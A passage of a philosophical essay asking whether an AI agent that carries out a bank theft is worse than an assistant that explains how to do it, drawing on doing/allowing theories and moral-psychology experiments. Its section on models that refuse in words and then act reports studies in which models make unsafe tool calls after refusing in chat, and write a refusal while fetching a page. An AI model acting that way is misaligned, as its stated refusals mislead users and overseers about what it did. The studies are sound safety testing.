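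In Trigger, the agent could remove its program on any day before Friday. Like the poisoner, it has a special reason to do so, stronger than its reason to stop a theft it had nothing to do with. But the same seems true of an assistant that explained the method on Monday and could warn the aunt on Thursday. The special reason comes from having contributed to the danger, whether by installing a program or explaining a method.

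A reductionist can say that a last chance to refuse is valuable for reasons the three factors already cover. The last person to decide may know more, and their refusal may come too late for anyone else to take over. If a thief's agent refused at five to midnight and the chance to steal ended at midnight, no other assistant could replace it in time, so its refusal would have a greater counterfactual impact. The matched pair has neither of these advantages.

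If being last still counts against the system, the three factors aren't a complete list, and the reductive view as stated is false. But a reductionist could add having the last chance to prevent the harm as a fourth factor and still deny that acting is worse in itself. It is the same kind of factor as the others, because it concerns who could have prevented the harm and when, and an agent can act with or without it.

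### Starting a complete causal process

Barry and Øverland have a test for enabling harm that doesn't mention who decides last. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, explains it with a cart on a hill. If Sue pushes the cart and it injures Bill, she does harm. If the cart is already rolling and she fails to put a rock in its way, she allows harm. If she takes away a rock that would have stopped it, she enables harm.

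The test is whether there is a *relevant action* and a *complete causal process*. There is a relevant action if explaining how Sue was relevant to Bill's injury involves referring to something she did. There is a complete causal process if an unbroken sequence links that action to the injury. Doing harm requires both, enabling harm involves only a relevant action, and allowing harm involves neither. When Sue removes the rock, she acts, but no complete causal process runs from her through the cart to Bill.

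This seems at first to separate Instructions from Transfer. The system does something relevant in both, but in Transfer its order passes through the bank's computers and changes the aunt's balance, while in Instructions the steps stay on the user's screen until he acts on them.

But the process in Instructions may be complete too. Barry and Øverland say that in simple cases a complete process transfers energy and momentum, as a push does. They also count the release of stored energy, so Sue does harm if she removes a rock that is holding a cart still at the top of the hill. The determined user is like that cart, because the explanation supplies none of the energy for the theft but sets off what he was already prepared to do. His eyes, brain and fingers are physical, so we can't use physical continuity to show that the process stops when it reaches him. We could add a rule that a free choice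 breaks the process, but that is the idea behind Hart and Honoré's principle, and we would have to defend it separately.

A physical test is also difficult to apply to the payment in Transfer. Woollard points out that a donation through internet banking or a registrar's declaration that a couple are married can be part of an unbroken sequence, although the concepts of energy and momentum don't apply straightforwardly to either. Barry and Øverland don't try to extend their analysis to such cases. Woollard would prefer a more general account of an "intact sequence", which could cover them.

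Even shooting somebody can amount to removing a barrier. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer observed that this is essentially how pulling the trigger fires the bullet in many guns. A bank's software might work similarly, holding the payment in a queue until the agent's order lifts a block. Whether an agent has robbed the aunt or only enabled someone to rob her shouldn't depend on how a programmer designed the queue.

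Barry and Øverland also give a reason why the distinction matters morally, and this reason helps the reductionist more than the test does. They say that people "give rise to cost" when their location, movements or agency results in harm to someone. People who do harm usually have more control over this than people who enable harm. Barry and Øverland conclude that we should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it.

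The system has the same control in both versions of the matched pair. We should leave out the other assistant here, because Barry and Øverland make an exception for harms with more than enough causes. The system can then keep the aunt safe from this theft by refusing. If it helps, it exposes her to a 95% risk, whether it explains or transfers. If doing is worse than enabling because of control, then control gives us no reason to treat the two versions differently.

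The developer would bear most of the costs of avoiding harm, and may have to pay for safeguards or lose customers. A developer that accepted Barry and Øverland's general ranking would spend more on stopping its agents from stealing than on stopping its assistants from teaching people to steal. That makes sense across a whole product, because the developer usually has less control over what users do with an explanation than over what its agents do, but it makes less sense for the few users who are certain to succeed in stealing.

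Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, add that people who do harm owe more afterwards than people who allow it. Someone who breaks another person's arm should make a significant sacrifice to compensate them, while someone who merely let the arm break owes far less, or perhaps nothing. This doesn't settle what the developer owes in Instructions, because the system did more than allow the harm. The aunt's complaint that the system taught a thief to rob her is much closer to a complaint that someone broke her arm than to a complaint that someone failed to help her.

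### Imposing on what belongs to the victim

The remaining theories about victims start from what makes something ours. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, uses this idea to explain why the right against being actively harmed is so hard to override. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, he argues that if others could destroy my body whenever they stood to gain more than I would lose, I would have no real say over it, and it would belong to the whole community. So rights against harm have to be stronger than rights to help.

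The same thought applies, though less strongly, to savings. The aunt's money is hers only if her refusal to give it away can outweigh someone else's greater need for it. This could explain why even the need for a fairly urgent operation wouldn't justify stealing it.

But it doesn't explain why the operation would have to be more urgent in Transfer than in Instructions. Quinn distinguishes action from inaction. He calls people's agency in a harm positive when their most direct contribution to it is an action, either their own or an object's. Writing out the steps and sending the payment are both actions, so both count as positive agency.

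Quinn's remark about objects does help explain the user's part. He imagines a passenger who could stop a train before it hits a person tied to the track but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn says the passenger kills, because the train acts on his behalf. In the same way, an agent that makes a transfer acts on the nephew's behalf, so the nephew commits the theft, as the thief with the drone does.

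Howard-Snyder objected more generally that Quinn's argument doesn't show what is special about rights against harmful action. We could also give people a say over their bodies by making rights over the upper half stronger than rights over the lower half, though that would be arbitrary.

In *If This Is My Body*, Woollard (2013) tries to fill this gap with the idea of imposition. People impose on someone when a sequence of "substantial" facts leads from their behaviour to an effect on something that belongs to that person. A substantial fact is typically positive, such as the fact that a boulder is rolling, while the absence of a wall is normally a background condition. If others were free to affect my car or my body whenever they needed to, neither would really be mine. So for anything to belong to us, we need protection against imposition, although strong enough reasons can override that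 protection.

This theory does seem to separate the two versions. An agent that takes money out of the aunt's account affects something that belongs to her. In Instructions, the effect on her account comes through the user's decision, and Woollard says that an effect that comes through another person's independent will may not count as an imposition.

However, she explicitly leaves open what this condition amounts to and whether it matters morally, because her subject is the difference between doing and allowing harm. She therefore doesn't defend the part of the theory that separates informing from acting. The user decides just as freely in Transfer, so an opponent of the reductive view would probably have to appeal again to the order of the decisions, since the user's decision comes later in Instructions.

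Woollard's treatment of barriers suggests that imposition doesn't depend on whether someone informs or acts. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped behind a parked car, and Bob needs that car to reach hospital after a snake bite. If the car is Bob's, he may drive it away and merely allows the boulder to hit Victor, but if it is Victor's, Bob does harm by taking it. Bob removes a barrier in both cases, but only in the second does that protection belong to the victim.

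We can apply this to what the system tells the nephew. The secrecy of the aunt's password belongs to her, whereas a general weakness in the bank's software does not. If the system reveals her password, it removes her protection before the nephew has decided anything, and it has arguably imposed on her even if he never uses the password. Since some informing is therefore an imposition, a properly matched pair must give the system the same knowledge in both versions, and that knowledge should not include the aunt's secrets.

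A more radical objection applies to every theory that bases the difference on the victim's rights. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* describes a case in which Maria will die unless she gets to hospital quickly. If she passes Wilfred lying injured by the road, it seems she may drive on and let him die. If he is stuck in the middle of a narrow bridge, it seems she may not run him over, even to save her life. But Wilfred has no reason to prefer one of these deaths to the other. It would be strange if Maria had to give up her life for Wilfred's sake over a difference that doesn't matter to him.

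The objection is at least as strong in the aunt's case. She seems to have no reason to pay even £1 to have her nephew follow the system's steps instead of confirming its transfer, if her chance of losing the £10,000 is the same either way. She might resent one kind of help more, but if she resents it because she thinks it wrongs her more, her resentment can't be what makes it a greater wrong. The essay makes the same point about Wilfred.

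Woollard could answer that ownership protects a person's authority as well as their welfare. A stranger who borrows my car and returns it undamaged has ignored my authority even if I am no worse off. This is a good defence of the distinction between doing and allowing. But the nephew overrides the aunt's authority with the system's knowing help in both Instructions and Transfer, and it isn't clear that she has a further interest in whether he or the system sends the order.

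The essay's objection concerns only whether a distinction matters in itself. It doesn't rule out practical reasons for drawing one, such as having a rule that people can easily check. A bank can see whether an AI agent has logged in to an account more easily than it can find out what an assistant told a customer, which may be a good reason for a stricter rule on agents.

### Special responsibility for what one does

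In his 2004 paper "Doing and Allowing", Samuel Scheffler approaches the question from the perspective of the person who acts. He argues that people who hold one another responsible have to draw some line between doing and allowing, though he doesn't say exactly where it falls. According to *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, his argument has two parts.

The first part starts from the idea that to hold myself to a moral requirement, I have to see it as my task to regulate my own conduct in the light of reasons. Regulating my conduct is something I do, not something I merely allow to happen. So in accepting any moral requirement, I already give special importance to what I do and take special responsibility for it.

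In the second part, Scheffler argues that the requirements themselves must include this distinction. Suppose morality required only that we make the best use of every opportunity to affect the world. We would then have to see our own agency, and other people's, purely as a means of producing good outcomes. But we treat people who break moral requirements as deserving blame, and whether they deserve it doesn't depend on the results of blaming them. Scheffler concludes that such a morality is unstable, because holding people to it involves an attitude that its content leaves out.

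Even if the whole argument succeeds, it doesn't separate informing from acting. An assistant that writes out the steps has done something, not merely failed to stop a theft. A person who took special responsibility for what they do would take it for teaching a thief as well as for stealing. Scheffler asks only for some distinction of this kind, so a line between contributing to harm and failing to prevent it might satisfy him. To show that acting is worse than informing, one would have to argue that the nephew's response to the steps isn't part of what the assistant does, which is the question at issue. On Blomberg's view, another person's response can be part of what someone is responsible for, as Mouzone's death was when Stringer told Omar the truth.

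*Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Kamm's view that machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can. Reasons that concern the victim may therefore apply equally to people and machines, but those that depend on the agent's personal point of view may not apply to a machine without subjective experiences. Scheffler's argument depends on how agents must see themselves, so it is weaker when applied to an AI than Quinn's or Woollard's.

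If AI systems can't take special responsibility, the people who build and use them must bear it. The nephew steals in both versions. The developer also does the same things in both, since it trains one system and releases it with the same access. Someone might reply that the agent's payments count as the developer's own acts, as an employee's acts sometimes count as the employer's, while a user's payments do not.

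That could become true. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* cites Woollard's 2023 argument that, for machines, how the distinction applies to designers and users depends partly on norms and conventions that people have yet to establish. A legislature might make developers repay any money their agents steal, perhaps because developers can insure against the loss. The aunt would then have a stronger claim in Transfer than in Instructions. But her stronger claim would come from the law and the reasons for passing it, and the legislature could have extended the same rule to explanations.

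### When explaining is riskier than acting

If acting is worse in itself, we should be able to say how much worse. We can look for an answer in a case where explaining carries more risk. Suppose there is no other assistant, and the bank has become suspicious of automated payments, so the agent's transfer has only a 40% chance of going through. The nephew, following instructions, would still succeed 95% of the time. The expected loss is now £9,500 if the agent explains and £4,000 if it acts.

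Suppose a developer found that one of its systems explained how to commit thefts like this and another carried them out, and it could repair only one today. The reductive view implies that it should start with the one that explains. A developer that knows these figures would also deserve more blame for leaving that system running. The aunt would be owed compensation only if the money were taken, so out of 100 such cases, 95 victims would need repayment after an explanation and 40 after an attempted transfer.

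The good needed to justify helping doesn't change in the same way. If the nephew wants the money for his sister's operation, an agent that fails to steal it 60% of the time also fails to pay for the operation 60% of the time. The benefit shrinks along with the harm, so on the reductive view a lower chance of success doesn't make the theft easier to justify.

Explaining the method also lets the nephew use it again, whereas after a transfer he knows no more than before. If he used it on two more relatives with the same savings and the same chance of success, the expected loss would rise to £28,500. Instructions would therefore carry more risk than Transfer unless we exclude this possibility from the matched pair, perhaps by supposing that the bank fixes the weakness the next morning.

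We can raise the agent's chance of success from 40% until its conduct seems exactly as bad as explaining. If that happens only at 95%, acting and explaining are equally bad when their risks are equal. If it happens at 80%, acting counts about 1.19 times as much as explaining for the same risk (0.95 ÷ 0.8). Someone who already finds the two equally bad at 40% gives acting almost 2.4 times the weight. These ratios might change with the size of the theft or the reason for it, so we would have to repeat the comparison with other amounts and motives.

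Someone who thinks that acting is always worse, however small its risk, must accept a much stronger claim than this. If an agent with a 5% chance of success behaves worse than an assistant whose explanation succeeds 95% of the time, harm from acting must count more than 19 times as much as harm from informing. A developer that trained its models this way would have to prefer 19 thefts by users following its models' instructions to one theft by its own agent.

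## What experiments show about judgments of matched cases

The verdicts on the nephew and his aunt came from reasoning about invented cases, and other people might judge those cases differently. If participants in experiments consistently found acting worse than informing when the three factors were equal, that would be some evidence for a difference the factors don't explain. But an experimenter can only state in a story that the factors are equal. Readers who doubt that an explanation is as likely as a transfer to lead to a theft are still judging unequal cases.

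### Whether people accept the stated facts

Moral psychologists usually tell participants the outcome of each choice. In the switch dilemma, which Bennett used, someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man, although each act kills one person and saves five.

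*Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies with 968 participants. People replaced the stated outcomes with their own estimates, even when told explicitly what an action would lead to, and these estimates influenced their moral judgments. Someone who objects to pushing the man may therefore object partly because they doubt his body would stop the trolley. Ryazanov and colleagues warn that features such as intention may seem to matter morally partly because they change how likely people think an outcome is.

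Shou and Song (2017) measured these beliefs in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*. They gave each of 112 people one of two stories. In one, a truck driver can avoid knocking a car with five passengers off a cliff by swerving into a bystander. In the other, a gangster will shoot five hostages unless the participant pushes an innocent person over a cliff. Killing one person seemed morally better to 82% of the truck group but only 47% of the hostage group. The hostage group also thought it less likely that the killing would save the five, which is understandable because the gangster might break his word.

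The estimates might have been excuses that people made up after choosing. To check this, Shou and Song ran a second study with 401 people. Some of them estimated the probabilities before making a choice. Others had an extra option in which nobody died, so most of them didn't have to justify killing or refusing to kill. The estimates were similar in every group, which suggests that they were genuine beliefs.

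In the first study, a difference between the two stories remained after the researchers adjusted for beliefs about probability. In the second, choices differed by more than 30 percentage points before the adjustment, but the difference that remained afterward was small enough to be due to chance. Beliefs about probability can therefore explain much of what looks like a response to the kind of action.

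With a wider range of stories, more of the difference remained. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) gave 84 people 18 dilemmas, nine of them "personal", like pushing the man, and nine "impersonal", like diverting the trolley. The stories said that each outcome "will" happen, but when participants estimated the chance that the killing would save the five, only 14% of their estimates were 100%. On average, they put that chance at 84% for diverting the trolley and 69% for pushing the man.

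After adjustment for all these estimates, the odds that a participant approved of the killing were still about 3.5 times as high in the impersonal dilemmas. (The published ratio is 1.88, but the researchers coded the two types as −1 and 1, so the full difference is 1.88 squared.) Something besides believed probability seems to matter. It may have nothing to do with the difference between acting and informing, because someone acts in both types of dilemma. The types also differ in physical force and often in whether the victim's body is the means of rescue, which could explain the result instead.

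In a second experiment with 272 people, Shou and colleagues compared the word "will" with the figure "100%". Approval of the killing was 4 to 14 percentage points higher with the figure in all seven dilemmas for which they give results. Experimenters who want readers to treat an outcome as certain should therefore use a number. But the figure did little to narrow the gap between diverting the trolley (82% approval) and pushing the man (43%). The researchers didn't ask these participants for probability estimates, so we can't tell how many believed the 100%.

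The same problem could produce a false residual difference in the aunt's case. Suppose an experimenter states that the theft has a 95% chance of success in both Instructions and Transfer. Readers accept that figure for Transfer but lower it to 70% for Instructions, because they imagine the nephew losing his nerve. Readers who judged purely by risk would then find Transfer about 1.36 times as bad as Instructions (0.95 ÷ 0.70), and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that acting mattered in itself.

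### Direct harm and harm as a by-product

In 2002, the psychologists Royzman and Baron reported that people prefer indirect harm to direct harm. In the study that later researchers repeated, 54 people compared two ways of causing the same harm in each of eight scenarios. In one scenario, an official breaks the rules to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver. The official can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. Across the scenarios, people tended to judge the direct option worse, by 0.70 standard deviations.

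Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated the study with the liver scenario and one about a zoo. The zookeeper has to stop a parasite and will lose five species either way. He can poison the animals in which the parasite breeds, or poison the parasite with something that also wipes out five species. The results, in standard deviations, were as follows:

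| Sample | Liver scenario | Zoo scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 46 students in Hong Kong | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 314 American online workers | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Both samples pooled with the original study | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The preference exists but is probably weaker than it appeared in the original study. The large American sample is better evidence about these two scenarios than the pooled figures, which include the original result and therefore reflect six other scenarios too.

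An effect of 0.24 can also occur when most people see no difference. For their main analysis, Ziano and colleagues scored each answer as 1 if the direct option was worse, −1 if the indirect option was worse, and 0 if they were equal. The average and spread of the American answers imply that about 30% thought lowering the man's score was worse, 15% thought raising the others' scores was worse, and 55% thought them equally wrong. In the zoo scenario, the shares were about 43%, 17% and 40%.

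Some of the preference may come from beliefs about probability. In the American sample, 19% thought the direct option in the liver scenario was more likely to cause harm, and 10% thought the indirect option was. People who thought the direct option was more likely to cause harm also tended to judge it worse, but the correlation was modest (0.33) and doesn't show which belief came first. Other researchers could use Ziano and colleagues' published data to look only at people who thought the two options were equally likely to cause harm.

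Even if a preference passed this check, we would learn little from it about informing. The official changes the scores himself in both versions, and the zookeeper spreads the poison himself. In these studies, "indirect" harm is a by-product of someone's own action, whereas the harm in Instructions comes about through another person's decision.

### Carts, rocks and compensation

The three studies by Barry and colleagues are closer to the subject because they are about enabling. Each study had 240 participants, and each participant read one of eight stories in which a cart rolls downhill and injures Tom. John pushes the cart, fails to block it, removes a rock that would have stopped it, or puts down a rock that stops Tom from getting out of the way. Each scenario had a culpable version, in which John knows what will happen and could easily avoid it, and an innocent version, in which he couldn't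 be expected to know.

In one study, participants chose whether to call John's conduct doing, allowing or enabling harm. Enabling was the most common answer for both kinds of story with a moved rock. But the labels also depended on John's culpability. When he knowingly pushed the cart, 80% said he did harm and 13% said he enabled it, but when he made the same push innocently, the figures were 33% and 53%. If people use the word "enabling" partly to express a milder verdict, the label can't explain why their verdict is milder. An experiment on AI should therefore describe exactly what the system does and not leave participants to decide whether it "acted".

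Another study asked how far people agreed that John should compensate Tom, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What John does | Culpable | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart (doing) | 6.17 | 4.87 |
| Puts down a rock that traps Tom (enabling) | 6.00 | 2.60 |
| Removes the rock that would stop the cart (enabling) | 5.87 | 2.50 |
| Fails to block the cart (allowing) | 4.27 | 2.63 |

Participants treated enabling much like doing when John was culpable, and much like allowing when he was innocent. The system in the matched AI cases knows what the nephew intends and could easily refuse, so the results for a culpable John are the relevant ones. In those results, participants judged that John owed nearly as much for removing the rock as for pushing the cart. This counts against a large residual difference in what a developer owes the victim.

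This result doesn't rule out a small difference between judgments of pushing the cart and removing the rock. Only 30 people read each story, and the gap of 0.30 between the two has a margin of error of about 0.6 either way. Many answers were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for pushing to score higher.

The gap in the innocent column might partly reflect readers' disbelief. The story stipulates that John couldn't be expected to know Tom was there, but anyone who pushes a cart down a hill ought to look first. Fewer people would expect him to check for runaway carts before picking up a rock. If readers rejected the stipulation for the push, they held him responsible for carelessness that the story was meant to rule out.

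A larger limitation for our purposes is that Tom's injury follows John's conduct without anyone else making a decision. The cart rolls into Tom because of gravity. When an assistant explains how to commit a theft, a person must still decide to use the explanation. These studies can't show whether that decision makes the assistant's conduct seem better.

### Harm through somebody else's decision

*Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) put a second decision-maker between the agent and the harm. Its first experiment, with 150 participants, described a company that sells a cancer drug for $3 a pill and makes little profit. In the direct version, the company raises the price to $9. In the indirect version, it sells the rights to a smaller company, which raises the price to $15.

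People who read only one version rated how unethical the original company's behaviour was at 6.85 out of 10 when it raised the price itself and 5.05 when it sold the rights, even though patients paid more after the sale. People who saw both versions side by side judged the sale somewhat worse. The same pattern appeared in an experiment with 165 people about a property developer who leaves toxic waste on building land or sells the land to a company that does.

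The greater harm might have outweighed indirectness when people compared the versions, so the reversal doesn't show that indirectness stopped mattering. Later experiments in the series separated the effect of indirectness from that of the greater harm. Paharia and colleagues found that beliefs about the original company's foreknowledge and control didn't fully explain why people judged indirect harm more mildly. But in more reflective judgments, indirectness mattered only to the extent that it suggested the company had less foreknowledge or control. They attribute the remaining leniency to people's failure to consider the dubious motives of someone who works through others.

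These results give some support to the reductive view. A contributor's ability to foresee and control what the next person does is closely related to how probable the harm is and how much chance that person has to stop it. In these experiments, the leniency that such factors don't explain appears in quick judgments and fades when people reflect.

A thesis from Göttingen, *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, offers a similar explanation. When an action leads to harm through a chain of events, people may see a weaker link between the action and the harm and think the harm was harder to foresee, so they judge the agent less harshly. They are then responding to probability, even if the story makes the harm equally likely with or without the chain.

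Seeing both cases may not improve people's judgment, though. A comparison can draw attention to an obvious difference, such as the price of a pill, and away from something that matters more. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues also found surprising differences between separate and side-by-side judgments of risk, and they discuss whether either should take priority.

#### When the other party is an AI

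*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used stories about hacking bank accounts, which are much closer to the aunt's case. In one, a person tells an AI to make money by hacking accounts, and it does so. In another, an AI tells a person to do the same, and the person does. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

The AI's average blame was 47 when it carried out the hacking and 57 when it told a person to do it. So the AI didn't seem less to blame when a human choice came between its contribution and the loss. The two averages come from different groups, so the ten-point gap may be partly due to chance. An AI that proposes a crime also does something worse, in one respect, than one that only answers a thief's question.

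In another pair, the instruction was harmless. When a person asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to hack accounts, the AI's blame was 74. When an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack accounts, the AI's blame was 26. The AI in the second story had neither suggested a crime nor explained how to commit one, so it had done little to be blamed for. Its lower score is therefore not good evidence that the human choice removed most of the blame.

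Carro and Lagnado did not hold probability, counterfactual impact or human filtering equal across their stories. They measured counterfactual impact by asking how likely the loss would have been without each party. In the stories about an explicit instruction to hack, participants put the chance of the loss without the AI at 31 out of 100 when it gave the instruction and 22 when it did the hacking. The nearest measure to probability was how well each party could have foreseen the loss, which participants rated at 65 for the instructing AI and 52 for the hacking AI. Human filtering was not measured, but it varied too, since a person who receives an instruction can refuse or bungle it. The ratings show that a human choice doesn't automatically clear an AI of blame, but they can't show whether acting is worse when everything else is equal.

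### Models that refuse in words and then act

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined what AI models do when they can either answer a harmful request or act on it. It used 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each set of three prompts included an ordinary chat message and a similar request to a model with access to tools, such as a program for making a bank transfer or changing a student's grade. The third prompt added pressure of the kind people use to get round a model's safeguards. A fixed set of 20 rules determined whether a tool call was unsafe.

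The researchers tested five models whose weights are public, and counted how often a model that had refused the chat message made an unsafe call in response to the matching request:

| Model | Harmful chat requests refused | Unsafe calls after a chat refusal, ordinary wording | Unsafe calls after a chat refusal, added pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
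| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

With added pressure, Qwen refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but made unsafe calls for about 190 of those 289. System prompts that stressed safety reduced the gap in every model without closing it.

The gap leaves out cases where a model answered a harmful request in chat but made no unsafe call. With ordinary wording, Mistral made unsafe calls for 35% of all harmful requests but failed to refuse 56% of them in chat. Gemma and Command R also made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat. The headline figure of 66% therefore shouldn't be read as a general preference for harmful action over harmful speech. These results don't prove that the three models were more cautious about acting, though, since a model may fail to call a tool because it is bad at using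 tools.

Some of the gap may come from the wording of the requests, which changed along with the tools. A chat prompt didn't mention tools, while the matched prompt included an instruction to use a particular one. The researchers recorded the calls without executing them, so they measured attempts, not completed harms. The models are also much weaker than the best current ones.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found in *Before Retrieval Begins* that a model can even refuse and act in the same response. They asked seven models to use a given web page for a harmful purpose, and a written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the calls to the tool that fetches the page. Fetching a page does little harm by itself, but someone who read only the refusal would not know that the model had tried to fetch it.

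None of this is evidence about whether acting is morally worse than informing. Developers have trained models mainly to refuse in text, and that training doesn't fully carry over to tool use. Even if a model consistently refused to explain a theft but agreed to commit one, that would show how its training had turned out, not whether it was behaving well.

The results do matter for the probability of harm. The formulas for added risk assume that the system helps, so to estimate the risk from releasing it, we have to multiply by the chance that it complies with a harmful request. Gupta and colleagues show that a developer can't estimate that chance for actions by counting refusals in chat. If a system refuses to help thieves in conversation but helps them when it has access to a bank, its developer has a strong reason to work on its actions first, and the reductive view fully accounts for that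 reason.

### An experiment on the asymmetry

An experiment could use versions of Instructions and Transfer to test whether the three factors explain people's judgments. The researchers would state each factor as a number. For example, the theft succeeds in 95 of 100 such cases if the system helps and in none if it refuses, and the nephew never changes his mind or makes a mistake. Showing participants the results of 100 earlier cases might be more convincing than asking them to accept a percentage.

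The researchers would then ask what each participant believes:

- Out of 100 cases like this, how many would end in a theft if the system helped?
- How many would end in a theft if it refused?
- In how many would the user back out, fail or correct something after the system had made its contribution?

Half the participants should answer these questions before judging the system and half afterwards, as in Shou and Song's check. If those who judge first report a higher risk from acting than the others do, they may be adjusting their beliefs to fit their judgment.

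The analysis could use a simple model. Let *A* be 1 if the system acts and 0 if it informs. Let *P*, *R* and *F* be a participant's answers to the three questions, as proportions. Then:

rating of how wrong the system's conduct is = *b*₀ + *b*₁*A* + *b*₂*P* + *b*₃*R* + *b*₄*F*

The residual difference is *b*₁, which should be zero on the reductive view. If people cared only about added risk, *b*₃ would equal −*b*₂ and *b*₄ would be zero, since *P* already reflects human filtering. A nonzero *b*₄ would mean that people give a human check some weight beyond its effect on the probability of harm.

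Adjusting for people's beliefs removes too little of those beliefs' effect when the answers to the belief questions are noisy. Suppose people believe that acting is 20 percentage points more likely to lead to a theft, and that this belief alone makes them rate acting one point worse. If only 70% of the variation in their answers within each group reflects real differences in belief, the adjustment will remove only about 0.7 of that point. The other 0.3 will look like a difference that beliefs don't explain. Asking each question in several ways would reduce the noise.

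A better safeguard is to measure beliefs and also vary the stated probabilities at random. Some participants would read that the transfer succeeds 40% of the time, others 60%, 80% or 95%. The researchers could then see how strongly ratings respond to risk, and choose figures that lead people to believe the two versions are equally risky. They could also estimate how much more likely a theft by explanation has to be before people find it as bad as a theft by transfer.

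To address Kagan's objection, the experiment should ask participants to judge blame, justification and compensation separately, and should vary the size of the theft and the reason for it. People can give orderly answers to questions about justification. When Nelkin and colleagues asked whether someone should kill to save others, most participants opposed killing 99 to save 100, they were about evenly split on killing one to save two, and most supported killing one to save 100. The same method could show whether the operation must be more urgent to justify a transfer than to justify an explanation.

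Some participants should judge a single version and others should compare the two, given how much this changed the answers about drug prices. Adding Final Button and Delay would help explain any difference in ratings. If people rated Transfer worse than Final Button but no worse than Delay, they would be responding to the system sending the payment. If they rated Delay as mildly as Final Button, they would be responding to who has the last chance to stop the theft.

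The experiment would have to be large. If each participant judged only one of the two versions and the true difference were 0.24 standard deviations, each group would need about 270 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. A difference of 0.1 would require almost 1,600 per group. To count a null result in favour of the reductive view, the researchers would also have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, and show that the true difference is probably smaller.

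If *b*₁ stayed above zero after all this, the three factors would not fully explain why people think acting is worse. A defender of the reductive view could still say that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where acting usually is riskier, much as Rachels said about killing. That reply would be weaker if the difference persisted when people compared the versions and understood that the risks were equal. If *b*₁ were close to zero in every setting, opponents would have to rely on theories, such as those about ownership or the last chance to stop a harm, rather than on common judgment.

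Existing data would allow a partial test. Carro and Lagnado have published their participants' ratings, which include blame, foreseeability and what would have happened without each party. Other researchers could check whether the AI's role still affects how much people blame it when they gave similar ratings for foreseeability and for what would have happened without the AI. The data include no measure of human filtering, and none of the stories is about an AI that only answers a thief's question, so a new study would have to include one.
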